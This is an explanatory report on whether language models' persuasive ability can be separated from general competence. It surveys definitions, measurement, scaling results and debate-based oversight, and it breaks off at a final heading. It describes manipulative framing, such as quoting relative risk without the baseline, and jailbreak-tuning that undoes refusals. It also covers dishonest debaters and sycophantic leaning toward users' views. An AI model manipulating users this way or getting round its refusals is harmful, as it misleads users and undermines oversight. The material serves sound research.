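# Whether persuasive ability in language models can be separated from general language competence

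## What persuasion is, how it differs from explanation, and how it is measured

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write replies to what a user types. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. *General language competence* is the ability to write coherently, follow instructions, recall facts, reason and explain across subjects as different as tax law and cell biology.

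The same models are good at changing people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 19 models argued for political positions with almost 77,000 adults in the UK. In the average condition, agreement with the position rose by 9.4 points on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with a control group. This raises the question of whether the two abilities can be separated, for example whether developers could build a model that explains a pension reform clearly but is bad at persuading a particular voter to support it. The answer depends largely on what counts as persuasion, what counts as explanation, and what it means to separate them.

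### Persuasion and its neighbours

*Persuasion* is an intentional attempt to change someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasive and deceptive language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) classify it as a form of influence, alongside coercion (threats and force) and exploitation (taking unfair advantage of someone's circumstances). Unlike the other two, persuasion works through the listener's own thinking, and the listener can at least in principle resist it.

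Jones and Bergen then divide persuasion into two kinds. *Rational persuasion* openly gives reasons and evidence that the listener can inspect and reject. *Manipulation* covertly exploits or bypasses the listener's reasoning. Deception, which means causing false beliefs, is one form of manipulation, but a person can also manipulate someone by playing on their guilt without saying anything false. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) makes almost the same distinction, and concedes that the two kinds are hard to separate in practice. Its example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. Jones and Bergen describe a case that matters more for language models, in which a speaker uses only facts but selects the ones that support their case.

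Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation either, and lawmakers and AI companies have written their own. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts the main accounts into those that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, and as pressure that stops short of coercion. Each has counterexamples. Nagging seems manipulative to most people, yet it is done openly and tricks no one, so a definition that requires covertness misses some ordinary manipulation. Such a definition still suits language models fairly well, since much of the worry about them concerns influence that users do not notice.

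The philosopher Michael Klenk's account of manipulation, described in the encyclopedia, fits machines closely because it doesn't require a wish to deceive. Klenk holds that a manipulator influences people while disregarding whether the method shows them any reasons for the change. A training procedure that rewards changes of opinion regardless of their cause likewise takes no account of whether people were shown reasons.

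Researchers disagree about whether persuasion requires intention. Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of experiments, count only intentional attempts to move a person in a specified direction. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, instead define AI persuasion as any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs. They have in mind cases like that of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose conversations with the company's language model LaMDA convinced him in 2022 that it was sentient, although Google had not planned to convince him of that.

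The broad definition avoids the question of whether programs have intentions, but it is too broad for this report. It makes explanation a kind of persuasion, so the two cannot be separated even in principle. A clear account of how mortgages work, for example, would count as persuasion because it alters beliefs. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of a rationally persuasive output has much the same problem, since it covers any text likely to shape people's beliefs by giving them relevant facts.

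If the definition of persuasion includes intention, it has to say what intention means for a program. Jones and Bergen suggest looking at where behaviour that seems goal-directed comes from. A model may write persuasively because its training text contained persuasion, because its developers rewarded it for persuading, or because a user has just told it to persuade somebody. Persuasion can then be called intentional when an instruction or a reward has set a conclusion and what the model writes depends on that conclusion, so that reversing the conclusion would also change which facts the model chooses. *Targeted persuasion* is persuasion toward a conclusion that someone has fixed in advance, aimed at a particular person or group.

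Neither taxonomy includes explanation. *Explanation* is communication whose success depends on what the listener understands, not on what the listener comes to favour. *Honest argument* means arguing for a view that the evidence supports, without making false claims or hiding what counts against the view. This is a stricter standard than rational persuasion. A barrister's closing speech is rational persuasion because it gives open reasons that the jury can weigh and reject, but no one expects the barrister to volunteer the weak points of the case or to switch sides if the evidence favours the opponent.

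### One set of vaccine facts, used four ways

In a hypothetical trial of a vaccine against a winter infection, 10,000 people received the vaccine and 10,000 received a placebo. Over the winter, 200 people in the placebo group fell ill, compared with 80 in the vaccine group. One in ten vaccinated people had a day of fever. The trial ended too soon to show whether protection lasts into a second winter.

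A model that *explains* might write that the vaccine exposes the immune system to a harmless piece of the virus, so that the body reacts faster to the virus itself. It might add that out of 1,000 people, about 20 would catch the infection in a winter without the vaccine and about 8 with it, that around 100 of 1,000 vaccinated people would have a day of fever, and that nobody knows yet how well the vaccine will protect people next year. To test the explanation, one would quiz the reader on these points. The explanation succeeds if the reader answers every question correctly, even if they then decline the vaccine.

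If a woman of seventy who looks after a newborn grandchild asks whether she should have the vaccine, a model that *advises* gives her the same figures and adds a recommendation. It says yes, because a day of fever would do her little harm and an infection might do the family a great deal. It would also say yes to a violinist with a concert tomorrow, but would suggest waiting until after the concert. To base its recommendation on what each person wants, the model needs an *audience model*, which is what it has inferred or been told about the person it is addressing. Using an audience model to choose what to say is *personalization*. El-Sayed and colleagues put personalization at the low end of their ranking of risky mechanisms because fitting good reasons to a person does not damage that person's reasoning, but they add that it can make manipulation more effective.

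A model *advocates* when it argues for a conclusion chosen in advance, whoever the reader is. A health department might use one to tell older people to get a vaccine because it cuts infections from 20 in 1,000 to 8. This is open, targeted persuasion. It is also honest argument if the evidence supports the advice and the message mentions that the vaccine can cause fever and that its protection next winter is uncertain. If the message omits these caveats, the department is still open about its aim, but the argument is no longer honest in the strict sense.

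Finally, in the *manipulative* version, the manufacturer runs a chat service that looks like a neutral information desk. The service tells the grandmother that unvaccinated people fell ill two and a half times as often, that the vaccine cuts the risk by 60 per cent, and that she holds that baby every day. All of this is true (200 is two and a half times 80, and 80 is 60 per cent below 200), but the service doesn't tell her that her risk without the vaccine was 2 in 100. An opponent of the vaccine could use the same method to argue against it, saying truthfully that 98 in 100 people who went without it got through the winter free of the infection, while one in ten of those who had it ran a fever.

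The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a medical example of framing. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when they hear that 90 per cent survive it than when they hear that 10 per cent die. Some philosophers defend doctors who pick the encouraging version, since a doctor has to put the figure one way or the other. The encyclopedia objects that passengers on a packed train can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle any of them to shove a rival out of the door. Every explanation is selective, but the selection becomes a problem when it serves a conclusion and the listener doesn't know it.

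### Why the difference is hard to train away

Some of the differences between the four messages are in their wording. "Have the vaccine" is a command, and the line about holding the baby appeals to a fear. Most of the other differences can't be seen from the wording alone. Finding what the manipulative message leaves out requires comparing it with the full trial results. The aim becomes apparent only over many conversations, when the facts presented consistently favor the same side. Openness can depend entirely on the setting. A paragraph that misleads when it comes from a supposedly neutral information desk would be an ordinary advertisement under the manufacturer's logo.

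Developers train a language model in two stages. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict what comes next in a huge collection of text. *Post-training* is all the training after that, and it turns the text predictor into an assistant. It includes *fine-tuning*, in which developers train the model further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, and training on ratings, which makes replies with high scores more likely. A *reward model* is a second model that does the scoring. In persuasion research, it scores each candidate reply by predicting how far that reply will shift the listener's view.

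In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried two of these tools. They fine-tuned open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. They also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations, had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent whichever scored highest. This second method doesn't change the chatbot, so any extra persuasion comes from choosing among replies it could already have written.

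A developer could try to use the same methods to train persuasion out of a model. The examples and the ratings are both judgements about text, so training against commands and emotional pressure would be straightforward, but it would not remove the grandmother's 60 per cent. Training against statistics would, but the explanation needs statistics too. El-Sayed and colleagues propose classifiers, programs that flag manipulative passages. These might well catch threats or gaslighting, which appear in the text. Cherry-picking, which is also on their list of mechanisms, is much harder to detect because a classifier would need information about what the message left out.

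The aim to persuade is explicit when a user states it, as in "convince my neighbour to have the vaccine", and developers can train the model to refuse such requests. But the user can also leave the goal out and ask for the main facts in the vaccine's favour. If the goal comes from a reward during training, it need not appear anywhere in the conversation.

### How researchers measure a change of mind

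Both of the large studies by Hackenburg and colleagues use the same basic design. Participants first rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign them to a treatment group or a control group. The treatment group has a typed conversation with a model instructed to argue for the statement. In the newer study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the control group also chats with a model, but about a neutral, non-political subject. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the conversation, so the conversation explains any difference in their later ratings beyond what chance would produce.

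The *persuasive effect* is the average shift in agreement compared with the control group, in percentage points (pp). In its simplest form it is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings:

$$\text{persuasive effect} = \bar{y}_{\text{treatment}} - \bar{y}_{\text{control}}$$

Suppose two hundred people rate the statement "The government should offer the winter vaccine free to every adult", and the treatment and control groups, of one hundred people each, both start with an average of 48. After the conversations, the treatment group averages 61 and the control group 50. The persuasive effect is 61 − 50 = 11 pp. The treatment group's rise of 13 pp overstates the effect because the control group rose by 2 pp without anyone arguing with it. If the treatment group had by chance started at 50, comparing the changes would give an effect of (61 − 50) − (50 − 48) = 9 pp. Researchers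 usually make this kind of correction with a statistical model that accounts for each person's first rating, and they report a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range that shows how precise the estimate is.

An average effect of 11 pp could mean that everyone moved 11 points, or that a fifth of the group moved 55 points and the rest did not move. People who already agree have little room to move, and in the 2025 experiments the average effect was 15.2 pp among participants who were initially opposed, compared with 9.4 pp overall.

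More important for the question of separation, the 11-point effect includes whatever effect plain information would have had. If a third group read only the neutral explanation of the vaccine and ended up at 55, then 5 of the 11 points would come from learning the facts and 6 from the model's advocacy. Comparing against a control chat about an unrelated subject doesn't separate these two effects. The second rating also doesn't show whether people understood anything. Asking them how much they learned can't replace a quiz, because in the 2026 study Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims were associated with a feeling of having learned a lot just as strongly as true claims were.

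Some researchers also measure *information density*, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. Some measure *truth asymmetry*, the difference between a model's persuasive effect when it argues for true claims and its effect when it argues for false ones. Others measure behaviour. In the 2026 study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, those who had talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked with professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

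When participants in the attitude experiments were surveyed again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. Most studies in this literature measure opinion minutes after a conversation, so their results provide little evidence of what people will think a year later.

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and testing some kinds of manipulation on them would be unethical. Many researchers therefore use automated tests in which another model plays the listener or the judge, although persuasiveness rankings from different tests agree only weakly.

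### Ability, willingness and the meaning of "separable"

A model can score low on a persuasion test because it lacks ability or because it lacks willingness. *Ability* is what a model can do when it carries out the task, and *willingness* is what it agrees to do or tends to do unprompted. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) argue in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* that persuasion scores mix the two, and that researchers have no common rule for handling refusals. Of the seven academic studies whose tests they adapted, five do not mention refusals, one treats them as failed outputs, and one records them separately as a safety result.

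How refusals are counted can change the conclusion. If a model receives 100 persuasive tasks, refuses 60 and succeeds at 30 of the remaining 40, its success rate is 30 per cent when refusals count as failures and 75 per cent when they are excluded. The lower figure describes how the product performs for customers, while the higher one describes what the model can do once someone bypasses the refusals, at least if the tasks it refused are no harder than the ones it accepted.

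"Separable" has three meanings in this debate, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. The weakest is that persuasion scores vary independently of general competence scores across models. If models rank in a different order on persuasion than on reasoning, there may be two abilities. Dementaviciute and colleagues ranked fifteen models on persuasion tests and compared the rankings with general capability. Even a clear difference in rankings could have another cause, such as one model refusing more often than another or writing shorter replies.

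In a stronger sense, "separable" means that training can change one ability without changing the other. The fine-tuning in the 2025 experiments is a partial example. It raised the accuracy of the models' claims, which is one part of general competence, by almost 5 percentage points, while their persuasive effect rose by 0.26 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This result does not guarantee that training can also reduce persuasion while preserving competence, which is what a developer who wants a weak persuader needs.

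In the most demanding sense, persuasion is separable if an intervention can remove it from a trained model and leave the model's other abilities intact. Researchers call attempts to remove a chosen ability or body of knowledge in this way *unlearning*. Showing that it had worked would require testing the same model before and after the intervention. The model would have to become less persuasive on tasks it still carries out, since a rise in refusals would only show that it was less willing to persuade. Readers would also have to understand its explanations as well as they did before. Finding two existing models with equal competence but unequal persuasive ability would not show that anyone knows how to turn one into the other.

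## Four answers to whether persuasion can be separated

There are four main answers. Persuasion might be inseparable from general competence. It might be a separate skill that training could weaken. Training might be able to change only a model's willingness to persuade, not its ability. Or developers might keep the skill but make it work better for true conclusions than for false ones. Most of the work supporting these answers is about other questions, such as whether governments should ban persuasive AI or how people can supervise systems that know more than they do, so each position below is partly a reconstruction.

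To compare the four answers, suppose a government proposes to raise the state pension age from 66 to 68, and a 58-year-old bricklayer is undecided. A developer wants a model that explains the proposal well to the bricklayer but is bad at persuading him to support or oppose it.

### Inseparable: persuasion is competence plus a goal

1. To change someone's mind in conversation, a model has to write clearly, know the relevant facts, follow what the other person says and answer objections.
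2. Explaining something well takes the same abilities.
3. All that persuasion adds is a conclusion to aim at, and a one-line instruction can supply that.
4. So training has nothing to remove except abilities that explanation also needs.

To explain the bill properly, a model has to tell the bricklayer that he would wait two more years for his pension, how much public money this would save, and what would happen to people whose backs give out at 62. A campaigner against the bill would use the same facts but start with the people whose backs give out. A model that couldn't tell which of these facts matters to a bricklayer would be bad at both campaigning and explaining.

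Burtell and Woodside come closest to holding this view. "Communication is inextricably linked to persuasion," they write, and they doubt that a ban on persuasive AI could work because nearly anything might persuade somebody of something. For example, the Thai government supports Thai restaurants abroad in the hope that diners will think better of Thailand. A ban would have to cover "a significant proportion of AI" or leave many loopholes. But they count any change of belief as persuasion, and they are writing about law. They don't claim that training a model to persuade less would make it less competent, as the inseparable position requires.

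The way researchers score persuasive writing gives the position some support. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) contains a five-point scale for persuasiveness that awards two points for a clear and logical argument, two for appeal to the audience and one for confidence. A dispassionate explanation of the pension bill could earn the two points for clarity, and perhaps another for choosing examples from the building trade. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also notes that it is difficult to produce texts that differ only in persuasiveness. This is fairly weak evidence, though, because a scale that awards points for clarity will make persuasion look like clarity whether or not the underlying abilities are the same.

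A better argument is that if persuasive power comes from the trust a model earns by being right, no one can remove it and still have a useful assistant. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an online essay, argues that it will be in people's interest to believe what a very capable system tells them, and that the danger is that they won't notice when something is off. It considers the common picture of a persuasive AI as a salesman mistaken. *Risks from AI persuasion*, a forum essay, imagines an assistant that gives correct answers whenever its user can check them, so the user comes to rely on it for questions he can't check.

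The weak point in this argument is the claim that general competence and a goal are enough for persuasion. A persuader plausibly needs general competence, but the conclusion depends on the stronger claim. Some good teachers are bad at selling things. If a model can be like them, persuasion takes something more, and a developer might be able to remove it.

If persuasion can't be separated from general competence, models that reason and explain better should also persuade better, after accounting for refusals. Any training that makes a model less persuasive should also make people understand less from its explanations, and so score lower when quizzed on them.

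### Separable: persuasion is a skill with parts of its own

1. Some of what moves people adds nothing to their understanding, such as flattery or a pretence of belonging to their group.
2. Training can strengthen these parts of persuasion without making the model larger or more competent in general.
3. What training can strengthen on its own, it can also weaken on its own.
4. So a developer could train a model to persuade badly and explain as well as before.

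El-Sayed and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown, sorting the ways AI systems persuade into six mechanisms: trust and rapport, anthropomorphism (seeming human), personalization, deception, manipulative strategies, and changes to how a choice is presented. Under each they list the model features that contribute to it, such as politeness, praise and mimicry for rapport. The division is meant to let developers deal with each mechanism separately. For example, testers can try to provoke a model into fearmongering, and developers can use the results to train against it. A model can explain the bill to the bricklayer without frightening him or claiming to know what a day on a scaffold feels like.

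*Risks from AI persuasion* includes a guess that supports the same answer. It suggests that persuading most people takes "fairly standard tactics, rhetorical flourish" and faked empathy more than careful argument. Such tactics should also be easy to train, because people can report whether a chat changed their minds. The essay calculates that 100 million dollars would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats at 20 dollars an hour. Checking whether an explanation is correct costs more, because it requires someone who knows the subject.

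The essay, written in the time of GPT-3, before ChatGPT, claims only that persuasion could advance faster than general competence. It gives a 15 per cent chance that highly competent persuasion will be possible at least a year before AI systems can plan over long periods, and a 30 per cent chance for a companion or an assistant with more moderate influence. It calls these numbers "very made-up".

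One reason Hackenburg and colleagues gave for their 2025 experiments was the idea that training can strengthen persuasion alone. Developers already use post-training to improve models in particular areas such as mathematics. The researchers reasoned that, in the same way, even small models that run on a laptop "could potentially be converted into highly persuasive agents".

None of these works defends the inference that if persuasive ability can be strengthened separately from general competence, it can also be weakened separately. Hackenburg and colleagues are concerned about models becoming more persuasive. El-Sayed and colleagues want models to manipulate less, but they see no harm in the process of rational persuasion and don't want to make models argue badly.

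The step is also doubtful in itself, because training may strengthen persuasion by making better use of abilities that the model needs for everything else. A developer could reverse the reward model from the 2025 experiments so that the chatbot always sent its least persuasive draft. The chatbot would probably persuade the bricklayer less, but the draft it sent him might be the vaguest one or fail to answer his question.

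A more modest version of the position is easier to defend, namely that training might be able to remove flattery, pressure and false intimacy while leaving the model able to argue with facts. How much less persuasive the model became would depend on how much of its persuasiveness came from those tactics.

The full position predicts that two equally competent models can differ widely in persuasive effect. It also predicts that the right training would make a model less persuasive on tasks it still carries out, without lowering readers' scores on a quiz about its explanations.

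### Willingness only: the model can persuade but declines

1. A model with high general competence can persuade, whether or not anyone trained it to.
2. Post-training can teach a model to decline a task that it is able to carry out.
3. Learning to decline leaves the ability in place.
4. So developers can influence when a model persuades, but they can't make it unable to.

This position accepts much of the view that persuasive ability is inseparable from general language competence. It concludes that a developer who can't build a model that is bad at campaigning can still build one that declines to "get this bricklayer to oppose the bill" and offers to explain the bill instead.

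AI companies already restrict what people may do with their models. El-Sayed and colleagues mention policies at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that aim to stop people from using their models to produce content that might encourage self-harm. *Risks from AI persuasion* recommends that developers prohibit persuasive or manipulative uses of their products. There would be little point in prohibiting something the product couldn't do. Still, a company can adopt such a rule without any view on whether someone could remove the ability, and neither work says that refusal is the only option, so that part of the position is a reconstruction.

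*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, distinguishes a model's ability to persuade from its willingness to try. It says earlier work measured whether models succeed in changing minds but overlooked "the willingness of a model to attempt persuasion on harmful topics". It also warns that attackers can get round a model's safeguards with jailbreak-tuning, which is fine-tuning designed to undo its refusals. If refusal training had destroyed the ability to persuade, this light retraining would restore little of it.

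Refusals are only part of a model's willingness to persuade. A model might refuse to campaign against the pension bill but, when asked for a neutral explanation, lean towards what the bricklayer already seems to think. *Risks from AI persuasion* predicts something like this from models trained on simple customer feedback, because customers reward answers they want to hear. Training a model to give both sides without being asked would also change its willingness, and might matter more than refusals, since most people who ask about a pension bill don't ask to be persuaded.

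On this view, training should be able to change how often a model attempts persuasion without changing how well it explains. When the model does attempt persuasion, it should be about as persuasive as before, and bypassing its refusals should restore the full effect. If a model still persuaded poorly after the bypass but explained well, that would count against this view, provided the model was really trying to persuade.

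### Separation by truth: a strong persuader that works worse for falsehoods

Here the developer no longer tries to make the model a weak persuader, but wants it to be much more persuasive when its claims are true. The model may argue with the bricklayer as well as it can, but it should be much better at convincing him that the bill would delay his pension by two years, which is true, than that the bill would abolish it, which is false.

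1. A false conclusion has to rest on a false or misleading step somewhere, and a capable opponent or questioner can expose it.
2. Training can build on this by penalizing false statements, or by rewarding a second model for exposing them.
3. Neither kind of training makes the model less competent.
4. So developers can keep a strong persuader and still make it worse at arguing for false conclusions than for true ones.

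The best-known argument that truth has an advantage comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. They propose training two AI systems to debate each other. Both systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judges which of them said the most useful true things. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The researchers say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical matter.

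They show how it could hold with an example about prime numbers. Suppose a debater, Alice, states how many primes there are among the first million or so numbers. The judge can't count them, but can add and check whether a single number is prime. Alice must also state the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong and the two counts add up to it, at least one of them is wrong, and her opponent Bob points to that half. Alice then splits that half and gives new counts, and Bob chooses again. After about twenty rounds only one number remains, and the judge checks it. With Bob's help, the judge can catch a false total by checking about twenty sums and one number.

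In general, let $H(q,x,y)$ equal 1 if the judge sides with Alice on question $q$ after she has said $x$ and Bob has replied $y$. With one statement each, Alice can be sure of winning only if

$$\exists x\, \forall y:\; H(q,x,y) = 1,$$

which means that she can say something to which Bob has no successful reply. A longer debate adds more turns to the formula. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect players and enough turns, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They stress that this is an analogy and may not carry over to human judges.

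If the claim about lies holds, they hope both systems will learn to "tell the truth in the most convincing manner possible". They also hope the systems will be about as strong as systems trained without safety measures. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) discusses a stricter rule from the original proposal, under which judges vote against any debater they catch lying. Under this rule, the best debaters would never lie if lies really are easier to refute.

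Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *Truthful AI* without relying on an opponent. They propose standards that would require AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that a system should have been able to recognise as too likely to be false. A swindler using such a system would find it "hobbled because it can't lie to the target". They accept in a footnote that in many situations "strategically selected falsehoods could outperform the truth", which is one reason to have a standard.

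Evans and colleagues define narrow truthfulness as avoiding false statements. Broad truthfulness also means not misleading people with true statements, and they think it is too vague to enforce for now. The vaccine maker's information desk in the earlier example would pass the narrow test, since everything it told the grandmother was true. As a partial remedy, they propose letting people question the system, though this helps only those who think to ask. The grandmother could ask whether a trusted third party would judge its last answer misleading, and a truthful system would have to say yes or decline to answer.

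Other researchers have found weaknesses in the debate argument. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) contrasts solving algebraic equations with answering questions such as which of two immigration policies is better for society. It argues that a compelling lie may beat the correct answer on the policy question. The pension bill is much closer to immigration policy than to algebra. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how a dishonest debater can build an argument so tangled that the opponent can only guess where the flaw is and so can't show it to the judge. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* predicts that AI will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes, and calls it plausible that such systems won't be reliably truthful.

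An ordinary chat also differs from a debate because the bricklayer talks to one model, with no second model to object. Irving and colleagues intend the debate mainly for training, and say that afterwards the system can give its answer directly. Even if debate produced true answers, the same model might still argue well for a falsehood if told to do so in private.

The position predicts a truth asymmetry, meaning that a model argues more persuasively for true claims than for false ones. Training should be able to widen this gap without making the model less convincing about what is true. The position makes no prediction about conclusions that aren't simply true or false, such as that 68 is a fair retirement age.

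### Where the predictions differ

| Position | Models of equal general competence | Effect of training on persuasion | True and false conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inseparable | Persuade about equally well when they try | Persuasive effect falls only if explanations get worse | No specific prediction |
| Separable | Can differ widely in persuasive effect | Persuasive effect falls and readers understand explanations as well as before | No specific prediction |
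| Willingness only | Differ in how often they attempt persuasion | Attempts become rarer, but the effect returns when someone bypasses refusals | No specific prediction |
| Separation by truth | No specific prediction | Persuasive effect falls for false conclusions only | Larger effect for true conclusions, and training can widen the gap |

The separable position contradicts both the inseparable position and the claim that only willingness can change. Separation by truth is compatible with any of the other three, because a developer could train a model to avoid falsehoods whether or not they could make it a weak persuader in general.

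Whether persuasion can be separated from general competence depends largely on whether more competent models are more persuasive when they have had the same post-training, and on how far post-training can change either one without changing the other. Comparing models will settle this only if the tests measure something more than general capability.

How a model persuades matters just as much. If it relies mostly on facts and arguments that a good explanation would also contain, it will still be strongly persuasive after a developer removes the flattery, and the developer can weaken it further only by making it less informative. If it relies mostly on rapport and pressure, the developer can safely remove more of its persuasive ability. Tailoring a message to its audience is harder to classify, because a teacher also needs to know what a pupil already believes. If some people reason and explain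 well but persuade badly, the abilities can be separated, at least in humans.

Separation by truth depends on whether listeners resist false conclusions more than true ones when nobody is there to object, which is still unknown. The dispute between the separable and willingness-only positions is over whether a model trained to persuade less can still change people's minds once someone gets past its refusals.

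## How persuasiveness changes with model size and post-training

In 2024 the AI company Anthropic measured how persuasive its models were. People rated a claim on a seven-point scale, read an argument for it by a model or a human writer, and then rated the claim again. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) report from that work that Claude 3 Opus could argue about as persuasively as people with the right instructions, and that persuasiveness rose within families of models. They conclude that advances in technical capabilities "translate directly into better persuasive performance".

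A newer or larger model usually differs from its predecessor in training text and post-training as well as size, so any of these could explain why it is more persuasive. Knowing which one is responsible helps show whether persuasive ability can be separated from general competence, because a larger model tends to be better at nearly everything, while post-training can target particular abilities.

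### A single written message

In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues varied model size while keeping post-training the same. They fine-tuned open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, all on the same instruction-following examples. For comparison, they added two leading commercial models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, whose developers had done their own post-training. The 24 models wrote 720 messages of roughly 150 to 250 words, each arguing for a position on one of ten US policy issues, such as affirmative action or healthcare for veterans. In April and May 2024, 25,982 American adults gave their opinion on an issue after reading a model's message, a human writer's message or nothing.

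Size here means the number of *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside a model that training sets. A model of average size for the sample, with 37.9 billion parameters, moved readers by 5.77 pp. If $N$ is the number of parameters in billions, the fitted line is

$$\text{persuasive effect} \approx 5.77 + 1.26\,\ln\!\left(\frac{N}{37.9}\right).$$

Doubling a model's size therefore adds about 0.9 points, and multiplying it by ten adds about 2.9, whatever the starting size. Adding 63 billion parameters to a 7-billion-parameter model would raise its score by about 2.9 points, but the next 2.9 points would take another 630 billion.

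The researchers describe the returns to model size as "sharply diminishing". Each added parameter does bring a smaller gain, but developers tend to enlarge models by multiples, and on the fitted line every doubling brings the same gain. Comparisons between individual models are better evidence for a ceiling. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, although the researchers assumed that the commercial models had at least 300 billion.

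The researchers also examined why larger models were more persuasive. They scored the messages on *task completion*, meaning whether the text was legible, stayed on the issue and argued for the assigned side. Models that scored 2 or less out of 3 had an estimated persuasive effect of zero, while persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. After the researchers controlled for task completion, model size no longer made a statistically significant difference. Message length, reading level and the amount of moral or emotional language didn't reliably predict persuasiveness.

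Task completion means writing coherently and following an instruction, which is the most basic form of general language competence. Explanation requires the same abilities, so this part of the result fits the view that persuasion is inseparable from competence. But the two commercial models already had perfect scores and could not improve on this measure. Among models that could do the task at all, more competence seems to have added little persuasion, which counts somewhat against the claim that persuasion is only competence plus a goal.

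This evidence is tentative. The researchers hadn't preregistered the task completion analysis, and with only 24 models it is hard to separate two variables that rise together. A 200-word message also gives a capable model little opportunity to use its abilities, because the reader can't raise an objection for it to answer.

### Conversations and computing power

In experiments published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 17 models that had no special training in persuasion. Participants had back-and-forth conversations with the models that lasted nine minutes on average. The study included 42,357 people, but its participant total is 76,977 because some people took part in more than one of its three experiments.

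This time the researchers measured size by *compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used in pre-training. In their table of open models, compute works out to six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Llama 3 8B has fewer parameters than Qwen1.5-14B, but its pre-training took more than twice the compute because it was trained on nearly four times as much text.

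Across all 17 models, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain in persuasiveness of 1.59 percentage points (pp), with a 95 per cent interval from 1.07 to 2.13. The gain was 1.83 pp among the open models, which all had identical post-training on 100,000 general conversations. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, it was 0.32 pp, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. That interval includes both zero and 1.59, so it doesn't show that size stops mattering for commercial models. The companies' post-training methods differ so much that any effect of size is hard to see.

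The 1.83 estimate is the best evidence so far that persuasiveness grows with general competence when post-training stays the same. Some of the effect may have the same cause as in the single-message study, since the smallest model had only half a billion parameters and may have struggled to hold a sensible conversation about politics.

Post-training made a larger difference among the leading models. The following table compares the measured effects of four commercial models with the effects expected from compute alone. The expected effects start from the older GPT-4o and add 1.59 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. The compute figures are outside estimates, because the companies don't publish their own.

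| Model | Compute relative to the older GPT-4o | Expected from compute alone | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 1 | 8.6 pp (starting point) | 8.6 pp |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 1 | 8.6 pp | 11.8 pp |
| GPT-4.5 | about 5.5 | 9.8 pp | 10.5 pp |
| Grok-3 | about 12 | 10.3 pp | 9.1 pp |

Grok-3, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about twelve times the compute of GPT-4o and still persuaded people less than the newer version of it did. When the researchers compared the two versions of GPT-4o directly, the newer one came out 3.50 pp ahead, slightly more than the difference between the averages in the table. To get the same gain from size alone at 1.59 pp per tenfold increase, a developer would have to multiply compute by

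$$10^{3.50/1.59} = 10^{2.20} \approx 160.$$

The 160-fold estimate is rough. It falls to 44 if the slope is 2.13, the top of its interval, and rises to about 1,900 if the slope is 1.07, the bottom. The open models' slope of 1.83 gives about 80. The estimate also extrapolates well beyond the data, since 160 times GPT-4o's compute would be about 13 times that of Grok-3, the largest model in the study. Even a 44-fold increase in compute would be very large, and OpenAI achieved the same gain in persuasiveness in under eight months without, as far as outsiders can tell, making the model any bigger.

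Two versions of a model can differ in general competence even with equal compute, because post-training also affects how well a model follows instructions, reasons and recalls facts. OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed between the two versions. The newer one may have become more persuasive because its general competence improved, although it also made fewer accurate claims. The comparison shows that persuasiveness doesn't depend only on size, but it doesn't show that persuasiveness can change independently of general competence.

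All of these models are from spring 2025 or earlier. In the 2026 experiments that compared models with expert human persuaders, the initial effect was 12.9 percentage points, slightly above the newer GPT-4o's 11.8. The two studies differ in design and participants, so the small gap doesn't mean that persuasiveness has levelled off. Finding out how much of any improvement comes from model size would require testing newer models of different sizes with the same post-training.

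### Choosing the most persuasive draft

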